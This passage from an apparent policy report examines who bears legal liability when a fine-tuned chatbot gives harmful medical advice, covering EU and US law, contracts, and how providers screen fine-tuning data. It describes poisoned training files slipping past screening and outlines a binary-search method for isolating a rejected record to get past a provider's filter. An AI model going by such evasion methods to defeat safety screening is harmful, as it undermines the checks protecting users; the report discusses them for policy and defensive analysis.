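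Causation could still be a problem, because she took the painkiller herself. The European Law Institute singles out cases in which software merely prompts a person to make a harmful decision, and leaves them to national law. Her case is stronger than most such cases because she asked a direct question and followed the answer.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. The proposal is far from certain to return. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting the Commission's president disagree about it.

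### Negligence and product liability in the United States

If the woman lived in the United States, the outcome would depend partly on her state. Most states hold sellers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless. The summaries of American law that judges consult define products as tangible, but the European Law Institute's survey finds that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. People have filed thousands of suits over social media and chatbots. Many of the suits have settled, and few have reached a final appeal.

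In *K.G.M.*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. The verdict shows that a jury can treat software design as a cause of personal injury, but it concerned social media and doesn't bind other courts. *Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to the pharmacy's case. The parents of a boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached him. That suit concerns OpenAI's own chatbot, so even a ruling for the parents wouldn't settle how to divide responsibility when a customer has retrained the model.

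Internet companies often defend themselves with section 230, a federal law that protects them from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. Appeals courts disagree about whether this covers a platform's algorithm. One treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, while another refused to separate Meta's algorithm from the posts it distributed. The provider could adapt this defense by arguing that the dangerous answer came from the data seller. But the model generated the sentence the woman read, and that sentence may not have appeared in the training data.

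A negligence claim turns on whether a company took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula from 1947 treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Judges use it as a guide more than as a calculation, but it helps to see what a plaintiff would argue about audits. In the earlier scenario, single audits of 10,000 jobs cost about $10,000, caught two of ten harmful jobs and raised about a hundred false alarms. If each alarm takes an hour to review at $100, the total cost is about $20,000. If a harmful model causes $50,000 of damage on average, the audits prevent $100,000 of damage, and skipping them looks careless. At $5,000 per model they prevent only $10,000, and skipping them looks reasonable.

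The provider would dispute those detection rates because they come from files that did not include wrong medical advice. The pharmacy would find it harder to defend itself under the formula. Having a pharmacist check a few hundred of the chatbot's answers would cost little compared with one serious injury, and the pharmacy knew better than the provider what its users would ask.

State laws on frontier AI would probably not help her. California's 2025 law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, but a job the size of the pharmacy's would add little to it. The law targets catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The AI LEAD Act would create federal liability rules for AI products, but it was still a bill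 in Congress when the European Law Institute completed its survey in June 2026.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

The three companies can agree in advance who pays. Under an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses from a specified kind of claim. Providers' business terms commonly make customers responsible for the data they upload and the applications they build, and let the provider suspend a customer that breaks its usage policies. In the pharmacy's case, such terms would shift the cost from the provider towards the pharmacy, which would then try to recover it from the data seller.

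An indemnity is worth only what the other company can pay and has agreed to pay. If the seller charged $5,000 for the dataset and capped its liability at that price, the pharmacy would recover 1% of a $500,000 claim. Before buying, the pharmacy could ask for a higher cap, proof of insurance, and a warranty stating who or what wrote the answers. The warranty would also help with subliminal learning.

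None of this binds the injured woman in Europe, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit a company's liability to her. But the directive doesn't cover financial losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent, and the directive wouldn't prevent that.

Some hosting arrangements involve a fourth company. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, each model's licence terms govern its developer's accountability for the model's output, while Microsoft hosts the model. If the pharmacy had tuned another company's model on Microsoft's service, it would need to read both the model's licence terms and Microsoft's terms.

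Microsoft also promises that a tuned model is for the customer's exclusive use, that the customer can delete it at any time, and that the training data won't be used to improve anyone else's models. Deleting the model after an accident could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Under the directive, the woman has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A contract should therefore require the provider to preserve the model and the training file after an incident, even if it suspends the account.

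### Whether screening creates a duty or shows care

A provider that screens fine-tuning jobs might worry that doing so makes it responsible for the result. In many American states, a company that undertakes to protect others can be liable if it does so carelessly, especially if someone relied on that protection. The pharmacy could say that it skipped its own medical tests because the provider had checked the model. Screening also creates a record of what the provider knew. If an auditing agent scored the job 6 out of 10 and the provider released the model because its threshold was 9, a lawyer would show that report to a jury.

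There is a good case for holding providers liable for careless screening. Only the provider has the weights, the original model and records of other customers' jobs. Without that liability, a provider could advertise its screening while spending almost nothing on it.

The provider's best reply is that liability for imperfect screening would punish companies for trying to screen. Every published check misses some covert files, so a provider that screened every job would eventually approve a harmful one. If each miss led to a lawsuit that used the provider's own audit reports as evidence, its lawyers might advise it to screen less or keep fewer records.

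This dispute matters more in negligence cases than under the European directive, where careful screening doesn't excuse a defective product. A European provider that checks less will injure more people and have to compensate them regardless of how careful it was. In negligence cases, it seems sensible to judge a provider on what it claimed to check and how it responded to what it found. If the provider told the pharmacy that the release test covered violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm but not medical accuracy, the pharmacy would find it hard to claim that it relied on the test for anything else.

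### Inspecting confidential files

The pharmacy's dataset came from a seller, but many customers upload patients' notes or legal files and have strong reasons to keep the provider's staff from seeing them. A leak could harm the people in the records, and some customers may have no right to share the records for this purpose. Customers who find inspection too intrusive can train an open-weight model privately instead.

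The argument for inspecting customers' data is that a provider that promises never to look at it can't investigate an alarm, and investigating alarms protects honest customers from being wrongly rejected.

Companies have begun to address the same conflict for conversations with their models. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes a preview called Private Safety Processing, in which an AI agent looks for signs of misuse across several conversations. OpenAI receives a signal but doesn't access or keep the conversations. It may then contact the customer, which can choose to share its data. Anthropic instead keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days and lets a small group of approved reviewers read them through a controlled system, with a log the reviewers can't alter. Some businesses that handle sensitive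 data were uneasy about this.

Either approach could work for training files. An auditing agent could read the pharmacy's file in a sealed environment and pass on only a score and a description of the suspected behaviour, but the provider's reviewers couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake. Asking the customer for permission to see the relevant records would solve that in most cases where the customer is honest. If the customer refused, the provider could withhold the model without making an accusation.

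### What to tell a rejected customer

Suppose instead that the provider had caught the problem and rejected the job. If it told the pharmacy only that the file broke its policies, the pharmacy might assume the rejection was a mistake and train an open-weight model on the same data. The woman would then be injured anyway, even though the provider had known about the danger. A specific explanation would let the pharmacy fix the file, complain to the seller and warn other buyers. It would also give the pharmacy a fair chance to show that the provider was wrong.

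The argument for secrecy is that an explanation that helps an honest customer would also help a hostile one revise its file. One detailed answer could also spread to many attackers, while an honest customer who gets a vague answer loses only time and money.

Withholding details about a rejection, however, protects less than it seems to. Suppose a single record among 5,000 causes a file to be rejected. A customer who learns only whether a file passed can split it in half, submit one half, and keep dividing whichever half contains the problem. This finds the record in at most 13 submissions, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. An honest customer has to do the same search to fix the file. Much of the protection therefore comes from limiting repeated attempts, and a provider that does this can explain more. The search works less well when the harm comes from a combination of records, so providers have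 more reason to keep the screening method secret in those cases.

The compromise suggested for audits, describing the model's behaviour but not the method, would work here. The pharmacy would learn that its model approved dangerous combinations of medicines and could see a few of the answers. A customer that has verified its identity and explained its purpose could also learn which records seem to have caused the problem. For high-risk systems in Europe, the provider may have to tell the customer, because a provider that owes cooperation to a company building on its model must disclose known failure modes.
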